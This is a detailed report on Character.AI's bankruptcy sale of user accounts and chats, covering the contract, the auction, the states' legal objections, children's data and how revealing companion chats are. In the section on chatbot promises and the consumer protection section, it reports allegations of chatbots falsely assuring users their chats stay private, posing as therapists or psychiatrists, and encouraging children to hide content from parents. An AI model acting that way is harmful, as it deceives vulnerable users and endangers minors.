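The signed contract was more specific about users than the template, and most of the new terms protected the buyer. The new terms appear in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

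The contract called for a court order that approved the transfer of account data and chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Users are third parties to the contract, so such an order would rule out requiring their consent before the transfer, the approach Richards had preferred for the 23andMe sale. The order might still allow an opt-out period before the sale closed, since Character.AI could delete the data of anyone who objected and transfer the rest.

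Character.AI made formal statements to the buyer about users' privacy consents, its age checks, minors on the platform and its dealings with state attorneys general. These statements lapse when the sale closes.

This is less bad for users than it sounds, because such statements protect the buyer and users probably could not have enforced them anyway. The buyer can usually refuse to complete the purchase if a statement turns out to be false. In bankruptcy sales, the statements often lapse at closing because the seller will pay its remaining money to creditors and have nothing left to compensate the buyer.

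The court order also had to find that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was not liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closed. If a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to self-harm in 2025, for example, the family could not sue Smirks and Pangs and would have to claim against what was left of Character Technologies.

Customers harmed by the 23andMe breach were in much the same position, and buyers in section 363 sales commonly ask for this protection. But Character.AI may not have enough money left for everyone with a claim against it. The two deals bring in $44.7 million in cash, of which Disney paid $7.5 million before the filing. The remaining $37.2 million is less than the company's debts, even before the costs of the bankruptcy.

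The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, made no commitment in the contract about privacy or safety after the sale. The court order also could not impose any obligation the buyer had not accepted, so the buyer could presumably refuse to complete the purchase if the judge added a condition it disliked.

The buyers of RadioShack's and 23andMe's data both agreed to adopt the seller's privacy policy. The Character.AI contract does not prove that Smirks and Pangs will refuse similar terms, because both earlier buyers made some of their concessions only after the auction had begun. Smirks and Pangs may likewise have been saving concessions for a settlement.

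### Who owns Smirks and Pangs

Buyers of bankrupt businesses normally set up a new organisation for the purchase, as Wojcicki did with TTAM. Her role in TTAM was publicly known, but Character.AI tried to keep the owner of Smirks and Pangs secret. The states complained that the contract named no parent company or investors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The buyer was three days old and had no record on privacy or safety that anyone could check.

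The states filed their objection to the sale on 20 November. Four days later, Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. Character.AI then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs belongs entirely to Octave Fund I, a venture fund that the firm manages.

Jackson's 30 November announcement still described the bidder's ownership and financing as undisclosed. His office may have relied on the states' earlier filing, or it may have meant that naming a fund does not reveal who invested in it.

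The disclosure came on the day bids were due. The states now knew whom to negotiate with, but it was too late to affect the contract that other bidders had to beat. At the end of November, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal still put no privacy limits on the buyer.

### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company announced the next day that the winning bid was worth "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International and Faisal report $24.7 million in cash. If both figures are right, the other consideration was worth at least $7.3 million. Some of it was probably liabilities the buyer had agreed to take over, but the company's announcement did not include a breakdown.

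The cash price rose from $10 million in the opening offer, which also included liabilities, to $24.7 million, about two and a half times as much. Comparing $10 million with $32 million exaggerates the increase because only the $32 million figure includes the non-cash part.

The runner-up, Immersive Holdings LLC, became the backup bidder and would buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs did not complete the purchase. It offered $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration, according to Faisal.

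The cash comes to about $1.30 per adult account in the United States, compared with about $23 per customer for 23andMe and 39 cents per name for RadioShack. As in those cases, the price also covers other assets, here including the AI models, the brand and accounts outside the United States. The buyer is also taking on a business whose recent losses would use up $24.7 million in about three months.

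### The accounts left out

When the company announced the auction result, it said that Smirks and Pangs would not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. This was an important concession, made less than two weeks after the states had objected to the sale of more than 2.1 million minors' accounts. The exclusion removes roughly a tenth of the US accounts from the sale, but the buyer loses little because the platform had already stopped minors from having open-ended chats.

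The company did not explain how it would decide which users were under 18. The 2.1 million figure counts only people who declared an age under 18. It excludes a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20, so that user's account would go to the buyer unless the company's age checks had identified the user as a minor.

Someone who used Character.AI at 16 and has since turned 18 is no longer an under-18 user, so the exclusion as announced seems to allow the transfer of everything they wrote as a child. To prevent this, the company would have to sort chats by the user's age on the day of each conversation as well as by their current age. It could do this for users who gave their real date of birth.

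The company also did not say what would happen to the excluded data. If Character Technologies keeps it, a bankrupt company that has sold its platform will be holding children's private conversations. A litigation hold, like the one on some of RadioShack's records, could prevent the company from deleting them right away. A sale order could name someone to keep the data secure and set a date for its destruction. Excluding the chats from the sale does not settle what should happen to AI models that may have been trained on them.

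### "Not a sale of user data to a data buyer"

In the same announcement, the company answered its critics by saying that some public reports were wrong and that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the new owner would keep the platform running, and users' information would move with the platform so that they could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories.

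That is a fair description of the deal's main purpose. A buyer who wanted only the conversations would have little reason to take over dozens of contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, or a service that loses millions of dollars a month. Many users would also be upset if a character they had talked to for years lost its history. The company added in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer was committed to maintaining its "high safety and privacy standards".

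The buyer plans to run the platform, but it could also use the chats to target advertising or train new models, or sell copies of them, as far as the law and its own privacy policy allowed. The purchase includes the company's advertising data and ad accounts, and an owner with large losses to cover has a reason to make money from them. The states complained that the contract did not require Smirks and Pangs to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or to honour requests to delete data. Users would find a general commitment in a press release much harder to enforce than a term in a court order.

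Users can still delete their accounts before the sale closes, while Character.AI's own policy applies. This is safer than relying on an unknown owner to delete them later, but users lose their characters and chat histories unless they export them first. It does not help people who have forgotten they had an account.

### The December hearing

As of 6 December, Judge Shannon had not approved either sale. He was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December.

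He has more room to impose conditions than Judge Walsh thought he had in the 23andMe case, where Walsh worried that TTAM would walk away. If Smirks and Pangs refused a condition that Immersive Holdings accepted, Immersive could buy the platform for $2.2 million less in cash. A condition that both bidders rejected would be riskier, because the company had said it would close the platform if it could not find a buyer.

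Jackson wanted the court to block the sale of children's data while the states took the legal steps needed to protect it. At the rate of loss reported in October, each month of delay would cost about a third of the cash price for the platform, though the cost may be lower now that Disney pays most of the former staff. Excluding minors' accounts meets part of Jackson's request, so the remaining dispute is likely to be mainly about adults' chats and the models.

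The company expects to complete both sales around 31 December, the deadline in the Smirks and Pangs contract. Disney's contract originally had a deadline of 17 December, so Disney has presumably agreed to wait or will have to.

The later date could help the states if they lose, because they would need to get a stay before the sale closed. If Shannon approved the Character.AI sale on 8 December and left the usual 14-day delay in place, the states would have until 22 December to ask for a stay, and perhaps until the end of the month if the company kept to its own timetable.

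## The attorneys general's case against the Character.AI sale

At the December hearing, Judge Shannon is also due to consider an objection that 42 attorneys general filed on 20 November. "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information," they wrote, as quoted by Hong. They said this applied particularly to chats that "either were created when they were minors or contain sensitive data". They were objecting to the opening bid from Smirks and Pangs, and the company has since changed parts of the deal.

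Four of the five states that held out against the 23andMe sale joined the objection: California, Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah. Texas, the fifth, is not among the objectors in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The states have objected separately to Disney's licence, which includes no user data.

### What the privacy policy allows

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls this a promise that the sale would break. "Monetary consideration" means money, and Smirks and Pangs is paying mostly in cash for a package that includes adults' chats.

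The company relies on the "Business Transfers" section of the same policy, which allows it to "disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, a financing or a "sale of company assets". In its reply to the U.S. Trustee, it argued that the policy therefore permits the sale and that the court did not need an ombudsman, though it was willing to accept one "under appropriate circumstances".

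The two statements are consistent if the first describes only the company's everyday business. Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, a company sells personal data when it trades the data for money or anything else of value, such as an advertising service. A company that shares data with advertising partners but takes no cash for it might therefore deny selling data "for monetary consideration". Most users would probably miss that qualification and take the first statement to mean that nobody could buy their conversations.

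In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), the U.S. Trustee found the business-transfer clause "ambiguous" because it allows the company to disclose personal information but does not mention transferring or selling it. The distinction has some basis, since a seller might show a bidder sample records during negotiations without giving the bidder any right to keep them. Judge Walsh drew a similar distinction when he interpreted the genetic privacy statutes. But Character.AI's clause also covers the "closing" of a sale, when the buyer takes possession of what it has bought. It is hard to see what the company would disclose then, other than the data being sold.

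The words "certain information" are a better reason to call the clause ambiguous, because users cannot tell from them whether a buyer could get their chats or only their account details. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the states, but courts have not settled whether a privacy policy is a contract.

The U.S. Trustee also pointed out that Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, "while the Debtor was apparently actively seeking to sell its assets". The business-transfer clause was already in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy*, a copy stored in May, in the same words, so the company did not add it in July to prepare for a sale. The Trustee asked the company to produce earlier versions and show how it had told users about changes. Those versions could matter to people who signed up years ago, although Walsh considered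 only the policy in force on the day 23andMe filed.

The special restriction in section 363(b)(1) applies only if Character.AI's policy prohibited transfers of personally identifiable information to outsiders. The states can argue that a ban on selling data for money is such a prohibition, at least for a cash sale. The company can argue that the policy, read as a whole, allows this kind of deal. Bot Mutiny sided with the company and called the policy the opposite of a promise not to transfer data. That goes too far, given the policy's sentence about not selling data, but the company probably has the better argument. Walsh wrote that he would have approved the 23andMe sale even under older policies that both ruled out selling data and allowed its transfer in such a deal.

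Even if the states lose this point, they might still have much of the protection that section 363(b)(1) offers. The court has already ordered an ombudsman, which is one of the section's two main protections. The other requires the judge to find that nobody has shown the sale to be unlawful. If Shannon agrees with Walsh that a bankrupt seller has to obey state law anyway, the states can still try to prove a violation.

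RadioShack's promise never to sell customer data helped the states win a settlement but not a ruling. The argument failed against 23andMe because Walsh found that the company's policy allowed the sale.

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, accepts that Character.AI reserved the right to disclose data in a sale. But she told Smalley that a policy users accepted long before anyone considered a sale should not be the only protection for their most private conversations, and she wants users to have to opt in. That is an argument for a better law or for a condition in the sale order, since it implies that the policy gives users little protection.

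### What the chatbots promised

Some of Character.AI's chatbots made a much clearer promise. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The attorneys general included this reply in their October notice, according to Jones, and the U.S. Trustee cited it too. A chatbot also said, when asked about confidentiality, that it would share nothing without the user's "explicit permission".

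The test shows that the chatbots could give such assurances, but not how many users received one. The company could find out by searching the chats it is selling.

A chatbot's reply is unlikely to count as a policy under section 363(b)(1), which applies only to a policy that the company disclosed to customers. Walsh limited 23andMe's policy to the formal document, excluding even the slogans on the company's website. A sentence that an AI model generated in one conversation is further from a company policy than a slogan that employees wrote and published.

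The states have a better chance under consumer protection law. An advertisement or a sales assistant's remark is generally deceptive if it was likely to mislead a reasonable person about something important. Regulators don't usually have to prove that the business meant to mislead anyone.

Character.AI has already answered a similar argument in Pennsylvania, where the state sued over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist. The law firm Dechert reports that this character, Emilie, had more than 45,000 user interactions by mid-April 2026. The company responded that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. It argued that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably rely on what the character says.

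That defence works for some conversations. If a user asks a pirate to keep a secret and the pirate swears on his ship, the user learns nothing about data storage. Users can also steer a character into promising almost anything. But a user who asks a "therapist" whether anyone will share the conversation may sincerely be asking about the service. That user can read a warning that the therapist is not a real person and still not know whether the company keeps the chat or may sell it.

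In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about refunds, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision is not binding in Delaware, and people have more reason to rely on a chatbot built to answer customers' questions than on one built for role-play. But the decision shows that a company cannot always avoid responsibility for a statement by blaming the software that produced it.

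Neither RadioShack nor 23andMe gave the states this argument. The nearest equivalent was 23andMe's slogan, "Your privacy comes first".

### Children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to get verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. The law covers services directed to children, and other services if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. The FTC and state attorneys general can both enforce it.

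Amended rules that companies had to follow by April 2026 also require separate parental consent for disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Character.AI could argue that giving the data to the platform's next owner is integral. But a parent who never consented to the collection of the data could not have consented to its transfer.

Kentucky's attorney general has accused the company of that failure. According to Jones, Kentucky alleges that Character.AI did not get parents' consent for children under 13 and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. FKKS's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* reports that Kentucky also alleges the platform had no meaningful age checks. No court has ruled on these claims.

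Character.AI has responded by promising to leave under-18 users' accounts and data out of the sale. If the company keeps this promise, it will largely resolve the objection for children who gave their real age.

COPPA matters most for the children this promise may not cover. Character.AI set a minimum age of 13 in the United States, so a younger child would usually have had to give a false age to sign up. If an 11-year-old claimed to be 14, the account is marked as a minor's and stays out of the sale. But if the child claimed to be 20, the account is marked as an adult's and the buyer gets it, unless the company's age checks have detected the false age. The states had already warned in October that the company might have filed children's data as adults' data, according to Rijo.

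Whether transferring the second child's chats would break COPPA depends partly on how the court classifies the platform. If it is a general service, the states would have to show that the company actually knew the user was under 13. If it is directed to children, a false birth date is a much weaker defence. The states can cite the platform's characters from children's cartoons as evidence that it is directed to children, while the company can cite its minimum age and many adult users as evidence that it is not.

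Before the sale closes, the company could run its age checks on accounts marked as belonging to adults and remove any that probably belong to children. Some adults would lose their chat histories by mistake, so the company would need to let them prove their age.

COPPA does not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17, so their protection depends on state law. One of the more relevant statutes is Texas's SCOPE Act, which bars digital services from sharing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, according to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI*, from the Texas Attorney General's Office. Texas investigated the company under that law but did not join the November objection, so the objection lacks the state best placed to explain the statute to Shannon.

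The objection is also broader than the company's promise because it covers chats that users wrote as minors, even if they have since turned 18.

COPPA played little part in the two earlier cases. RadioShack's ombudsman found no evidence of data from children under 13, and Walsh's ruling on 23andMe depended on genetic privacy statutes. COPPA helped regulators more against Toysmart, which had to delete the children's data it had collected unlawfully.

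### Consumer protection and privacy laws

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The attorneys general argue that selling chats after promising not to sell personal information is deceptive under these laws. They also say that the chatbot service itself "appears to violate" such laws, an objection that would apply even if the sale included no data.

The second complaint concerns how the platform works. In October the attorneys general alleged that its chatbots posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised conduct and encouraged children to hide content from their parents, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They fear that a new owner would continue these practices. Character.AI points to its ban on open-ended chats for minors and to safety measures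 it announced in 2026, including better monitoring and mental health resources for users who mention self-harm.

In the RadioShack case, the states used deceptive-practice laws to get a settlement. They did not pursue such a claim against 23andMe.

California's announcement of the objection also cites privacy laws such as the state's Consumer Privacy Act. The Act gives Californians the right to opt out of the sale of their personal information, and requires an opt-in before a company can sell data from children it knows to be under 16. But a transfer doesn't count as a sale under the Act if the information passes to a new owner as part of a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy, provided that the buyer takes control of all or part of the business and uses the data consistently with the Act.

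Character.AI's defence closely fits this exemption. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company stressed that Smirks and Pangs would keep operating the platform and that user information was moving "with the platform". A buyer that wanted only the chats could not rely on the exemption.

Bonta said that the company's conduct was "illegal under federal and California law". That is hard to prove for adults' chats under the Consumer Privacy Act alone. He has a stronger case if he can show that the company deceived users or that the sale includes data from children under 13.

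The exemption does limit what the buyer can do later. If Smirks and Pangs wanted to use Californians' chats in a way materially inconsistent with what Character.AI promised when it collected them, it would first have to give those users prominent notice. They could then exercise their rights under the Act, for example by asking the company to delete their data.

None of the laws in California's announcement requires an adult user's separate consent before a company transfers chats along with its business. This is the largest legal difference from the 23andMe case, in which five states relied on statutes that required "separate express consent" to transfer genetic data. Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closer than most privacy laws because it requires a person's signed authorisation before a company sells consumer health data, which could include some conversations about depression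 or an eating disorder. But it too exempts a transfer in bankruptcy to a buyer that takes over the business's assets and follows the Act.

The states therefore have less statutory support for protecting adults' chats than they had for DNA. Legislators wrote specific rules for genetic testing companies, but the attorneys general have to rely on general privacy laws for chats, and those laws often allow customer data to be transferred when a business is sold.

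### Chatbot laws from 1 January 2027

California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around 31 December. If both dates hold, Smirks and Pangs will own the platform for about a day before the laws apply.

The attorneys general argue that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. It would be hard to block the sale with this argument, because Shannon is due to hear it more than three weeks before the new laws take effect, and a law about how a company must operate a chatbot does not necessarily restrict who may buy one. The company could also reply that the new owner will have to obey these laws like any other operator.

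The argument is more useful as a reason to control what goes into the sale order. Smirks and Pangs wants protection from liability for users' interactions before closing. The states have an interest in ensuring that nobody can later read the order as excusing what the chatbots do after closing. Shannon could add a sentence ruling out that reading with little burden on the buyer.

He could also ask whether the buyer is ready. Smirks and Pangs is a new company, and most of Character.AI's former staff have gone to Disney. A promise to comply from 1 January is more credible if the buyer can name the people who will run the age checks and respond to chats about suicide.

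Neither RadioShack nor 23andMe ran a chatbot, so this argument was unavailable in both cases.

### The Missouri ruling in a Delaware court

Judge Walsh's opinion, published as *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), does not bind Judge Shannon. It comes from a bankruptcy court in a different federal circuit, and no appeals court reviewed its reasoning. Shannon may still find it persuasive because few judges have examined these questions in such detail.

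The states would want Shannon to follow the part of Walsh's opinion on preemption. They generally argue that bankruptcy does not excuse a company from laws that protect users' data, and Walsh agreed. Some of the precedents Walsh relied on carry more weight in Delaware than his own opinion. Shannon must follow the Supreme Court's 1924 decision on the sale of an exchange seat and the Third Circuit decision that applied state limits on selling the right to sue.

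The company would prefer the part on privacy policies. If Shannon also considers only the formal document and accepts a general clause about business sales, the chatbots' assurances and the sentence about not selling data would carry much less weight under section 363(b)(1).

Walsh's reasons for not requiring consent are harder for Character.AI to use. They depended on continuity at 23andMe and on the use of a subsidiary. Smirks and Pangs is an outsider with no record of running a chatbot, and it is buying the platform directly. Even without a statute like the ones that protect DNA, the states could cite these differences if they asked Shannon to make consent a condition of the sale.

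### The buyer's identity

When the states objected on 20 November, they did not know who owned Smirks and Pangs. Character.AI had asked the court the day before for permission to keep the buyer's financial sponsor confidential. Hong reported that the company called the information "commercially sensitive" and argued that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and make it harder to compete in AI.

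Users' interest in knowing who might soon hold their conversations outweighed the good reasons a fund may have for hiding its plans from competitors. Users can delete their accounts before the sale closes, and many would want to know who the buyer is before deciding. After Shannon required the company to name Octave Advisors, the U.S. Trustee and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to Giella.

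The attorneys general also objected that the bidder's contract allowed foreign investors to take part and required that their names be disclosed only to Character.AI. They further objected that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble without sharing it with the court, the states or users. Sellers often give bidders confidential documents, but these documents might show whether the platform was safe enough to keep running.

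According to California's announcement, the only employee Smirks and Pangs had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although Character.AI had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. A job offer in a sale contract does not prove an earlier connection, but it could matter when Shannon decides whether Smirks and Pangs is buying in good faith, because a good-faith buyer gets strong protection if the states appeal.

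In the earlier cases, the states knew who was behind both buyers, so anonymity was not an issue. The states now know who owns Smirks and Pangs too, but they can still question whether it is a suitable buyer. The Toysmart settlement required a buyer in a related market, and Smirks and Pangs would become a chatbot company only through this purchase.

### Resale and deletion

The November contract did not bind the buyer to Character.AI's privacy policy or to users' deletion requests. The states also complained that Smirks and Pangs could hand the chats to an affiliate or a later purchaser without notifying anyone outside the deal, as Bot Mutiny reported. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, warned that the buyer could do whatever it wanted with the chats (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

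That criticism of the contract is fair, but it overstates the buyer's freedom. Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, people can ask a covered business to delete data it has collected from them, whatever its purchase contract says. Privacy acts in several other states give similar rights. The missing contract terms matter most to people in states without such a law, who would depend on the buyer's policy.

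The buyers in both earlier cases accepted limits on resale, and TTAM promised 23andMe's customers a permanent right to delete their data. The buyers made these promises in negotiations, and no judge ruled that the law required them.

Character.AI answers that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has made a general commitment to the company's existing standards. This would benefit users in every state if the buyer kept it, but the announcement contains no rule about resale, no deadline for deletion requests and no way for users to complain to the court.

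### The October conditions

The attorneys general had told bidders what they wanted well before Smirks and Pangs existed. Their notice of 14 October was not a formal objection. They wrote that they were filing it "out of an abundance of caution" to alert everyone to "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. They set out nine conditions for any buyer of the platform or its data. Among them, according to Rijo, were:

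- Effective age checks.
- Removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
- No training of AI models on chats beyond what users had consented to.
- Advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account.

The last of these, an account-level choice, applies on both a user's phone and laptop. If an opt-out works on only one device, a user who refuses targeted advertising on the phone has to refuse it again on the laptop.

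The conditions go further than most of what the states won from the earlier buyers. RadioShack's buyer did not have to redesign its shops to protect the customers on its mailing list. Character.AI's buyer will use the chats in the same service as the characters, which can pose as doctors, so the states want rules for both the chats and the characters.

According to Rijo, the company's template contract left out all nine conditions and excluded objections and investigations by attorneys general from the definition of a "material adverse effect", a serious problem that may allow a buyer to abandon a purchase. Under the template, a buyer could not cite the states' opposition as such a problem.

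Some of the conditions repeat what state law may already require. Putting them in the sale order would still help, because the states could ask Shannon to enforce the order instead of starting a new lawsuit in each state.

### What the revised deal changes

In November, the states asked Shannon to reject the proposed sale terms, refuse Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, and deny it a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include protections for users. They also asked him to exclude AI models trained on the sensitive data. By 6 December, the company and the court had met some of these requests.

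| What the states wanted | Position on 6 December |
|---|---|
| The buyer's identity | Octave Advisors named; the states also wanted its investors |
| No sale of registered minors' accounts | Promised |
| No sale of chats from minors who gave an adult age | Not promised |
| No sale of chats that adults wrote as minors | Not promised |
| No sale of adults' sensitive chats | Still in the sale |
| A buyer bound by the privacy policy, opt-outs and deletion requests | General commitment to privacy standards only |
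| Limits on resale | None announced |
| Effective age checks and no fake professionals | General commitment to safety standards only |
| No sale of AI models trained on sensitive data | Models still in the sale |
| Another lead bidder, and no fee for Smirks and Pangs | Shannon approved the bidder; no fee is due if it completes the purchase |

The News International reported on 3 December, after the company had announced these changes, that state regulators were still opposing the deal.

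The buyer could easily meet several of the remaining requests if it plans to run the platform as the company describes. Smirks and Pangs could agree in the sale order to keep the current privacy policy, delete data on request and give notice before any resale. RadioShack's buyer accepted comparable limits on a list of names and purchases. Excluding adults' sensitive chats would be much harder, because users expect their characters to remember those conversations, which is the company's stated reason for transferring them.

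## What companion chats reveal, compared with purchase records and genomes

The attorneys general want Character.AI to keep its most sensitive chats out of the sale. The ombudsmen in the earlier cases considered 23andMe's genetic data extremely sensitive and RadioShack's purchase records not sensitive. Companion chats can reveal more about what a person thinks and plans than either kind of data. But they mix fact with fiction, go out of date, and don't expose a whole family the way DNA does.

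### What a Character.AI record contains

Users talk with a character for weeks or months, and Character.AI stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Some users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. In other chats, characters drew adults and children into explicit sexual conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

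Character.AI links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, which identifies an internet connection and often shows roughly where it is. The record may also include other location data, and it includes a risk score if the company has flagged the user. The scores alone could do harm, because a new owner could use them to pick out troubled users without reading their chats.

| | RadioShack's purchase records | 23andMe's genetic data | Character.AI's chats |
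|---|---|---|---|
| What they contain | Products, prices, dates and stores, with names and addresses | Raw genetic code, health surveys and family trees | Everything the user and the character wrote, with a profile, an IP address and sometimes a risk score |
| Whom else they expose | Hardly anyone | Blood relatives, including those not yet born | Anyone the user talked about |
| Whether they can change | Addresses and tastes soon go out of date | The genome stays the same for life | Plans and moods change, but past events don't |
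| Whether removing names protects people | Usually, if each person made only a few purchases | Not reliably | Not reliably, because people describe their own lives |
| What a new owner could do | Send advertising or resell the list | Develop drugs, estimate disease risks or trace relatives | Target advertising, train AI models or influence users through characters they trust |

### What people tell chatbots

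*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or nearly 2,000 per person. The researchers used language models to sort the sessions by topic. People sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the sessions, for example by discussing personal problems or their health. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0%.

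The researchers found emotional distress in 60.8% of the conversations in which users disclosed the most about themselves, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. One person recalled foster parents using the word "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent".

Only 11.8% of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. Many who came for entertainment also talked about their problems, so the company could not find the sensitive chats just by looking for users who wanted a companion.

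These figures come from people who agreed to share their chats. People with the most to hide probably refused, which would make the figures too low, but those who were very attached to their characters may have been more eager to take part.

ChatGPT users disclose a great deal too. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who used their legal right to get a copy of their data. Participants revealed personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual exchanges, or more than 500 exchanges per person. Location was the most common type, closely followed by details about family and friends, and then health. All participants had at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more, so they used ChatGPT more than most people do.

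The same study suggests that removing only the sensitive material from chats would be hard. RadioShack could delete a column of telephone numbers, but a Character.AI user may mention a diagnosis halfway through a fantasy story. Karnam and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-4o, to label the personal data, and its labels were right 79% of the time in a sample they checked by hand. Newer models would probably do better, but Character.AI would still have to decide what counts as sensitive, and even the human checkers sometimes disagreed with each other.

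Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions. It describes companions as a place where teenagers may disclose sensitive things, explore their identity and rehearse relationships. A teenager might therefore tell a character about their sexuality before telling their parents. People who post about their chatbots are probably more attached to them than most users, so the posts can't show how common these uses are.

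### One purchase and three weeks of chat

Suppose Dana buys a $45 prepaid phone at an electronics shop. The shop records her name and address, the product, the price, the store and the date. A company that bought those records might try to sell her a phone case.

That month Dana also spends most evenings talking to a chatbot that plays a retired detective. In the first week she grumbles about the dentist she works for, and the detective invents a murder at the clinic for them to solve. As a twist, Dana confesses to it. In the second week she mentions that her husband reads her messages, which is why she bought another phone. In the third week she tells the detective that she will leave on the first Friday in May, while her husband is away, and take their son to her sister's house in Duluth. She usually writes after midnight, and twice she says she has been drinking.

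Dana's Character.AI chat reveals why she bought a phone, whereas the shop's records show only that she bought it. She could be in danger if her husband saw the chat. It also exposes information about her husband, son, sister and employer, none of whom has an account or would hear about a sale of the data. The chat includes a false confession to murder, which software that scans for violence might count against her.

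Dana's genome might show a company an inherited cancer risk that she doesn't know about and that her son may share. It wouldn't show the things she has told the chatbot but chosen not to tell anyone she knows.

### Whether removing names helps

Smirks and Pangs would get adults' account information along with their chats, so it would not need to work out who wrote them. Removing names would matter if it later sold or shared the chats as anonymous data. Sydney Saubestre, the privacy analyst who wanted users to opt in, told Smalley that many people do not realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them.

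In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and had it identify people from their pseudonymous profiles or conversations. Some were users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and others had taken part in interviews with an AI interviewer made by Anthropic. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

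The researchers also developed a method for matching people across two databases without searching the internet. A language model first pulls out details that could help identify a person. For Dana, these would include her job, her town and her sister in Duluth. The program then searches the other database for people with similar details, and the model compares the closest candidates to rule out false matches.

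*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested a simpler method, which looks for similarities between a new conversation and those of known users. The method correctly linked 50–75% of users to at least one of their conversations in a dataset of about 30 users, but at most 10% among 500 to 1,500 users of a second dataset. Software that rewrites text to disguise the author made almost no difference.

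In both results, the method could wrongly match up to 10% of people who were not among the known users. With a million such people, that could mean 100,000 false matches, so the method alone would be a poor way to name everyone in a database the size of Character.AI's. It would be more dangerous in the hands of someone with a short list of suspects, such as an employer trying to learn which of 30 employees had written a particular chat. Neither dataset came from a companion app. Companion chats contain more personal detail, which should make matching easier, but people who write in character may disguise their usual style.

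An investigator can use relatives' DNA to identify a person. In 2018, the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied the data of 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests and estimated that about 60% of searches for someone of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. The investigator could then work through the family tree, using a rough age and location to narrow the search. This can work even if the person has never taken a test or written anything online. To identify the author of a chat, an investigator needs either other writing by the same person or facts that can be checked.

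### Whether a chat counts as personally identifiable information

A user's email address is personally identifiable information (PII) under the Bankruptcy Code, so the Character.AI sale includes PII even if the conversations don't count. The conversations are less clearly PII, because Congress wrote the definition in 2005 mainly for names and contact details.

If Dana types her full name or home address into a chat, she has given the company an item on the Code's list. Her sister's name is not on the list, which covers only the details of the person who provides them. An IP address might count as an "electronic address", although a whole household may share one.

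Most of what Dana writes would be covered only if it counts as other information that "will result in" someone contacting or identifying her. A judge could apply that test to each statement separately. Her job, her town and her sister's city might then count, because together they could identify her. Secrets that could hurt her but don't identify her would be left out, such as her drinking, since many people drink.

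A judge could also treat a whole conversation as one piece of information. The re-identification studies support this reading, since a long chat can identify someone even if no single sentence does. But "will result in" seems to require more than a possibility, and a method that identifies at most one user in ten would not meet that standard.

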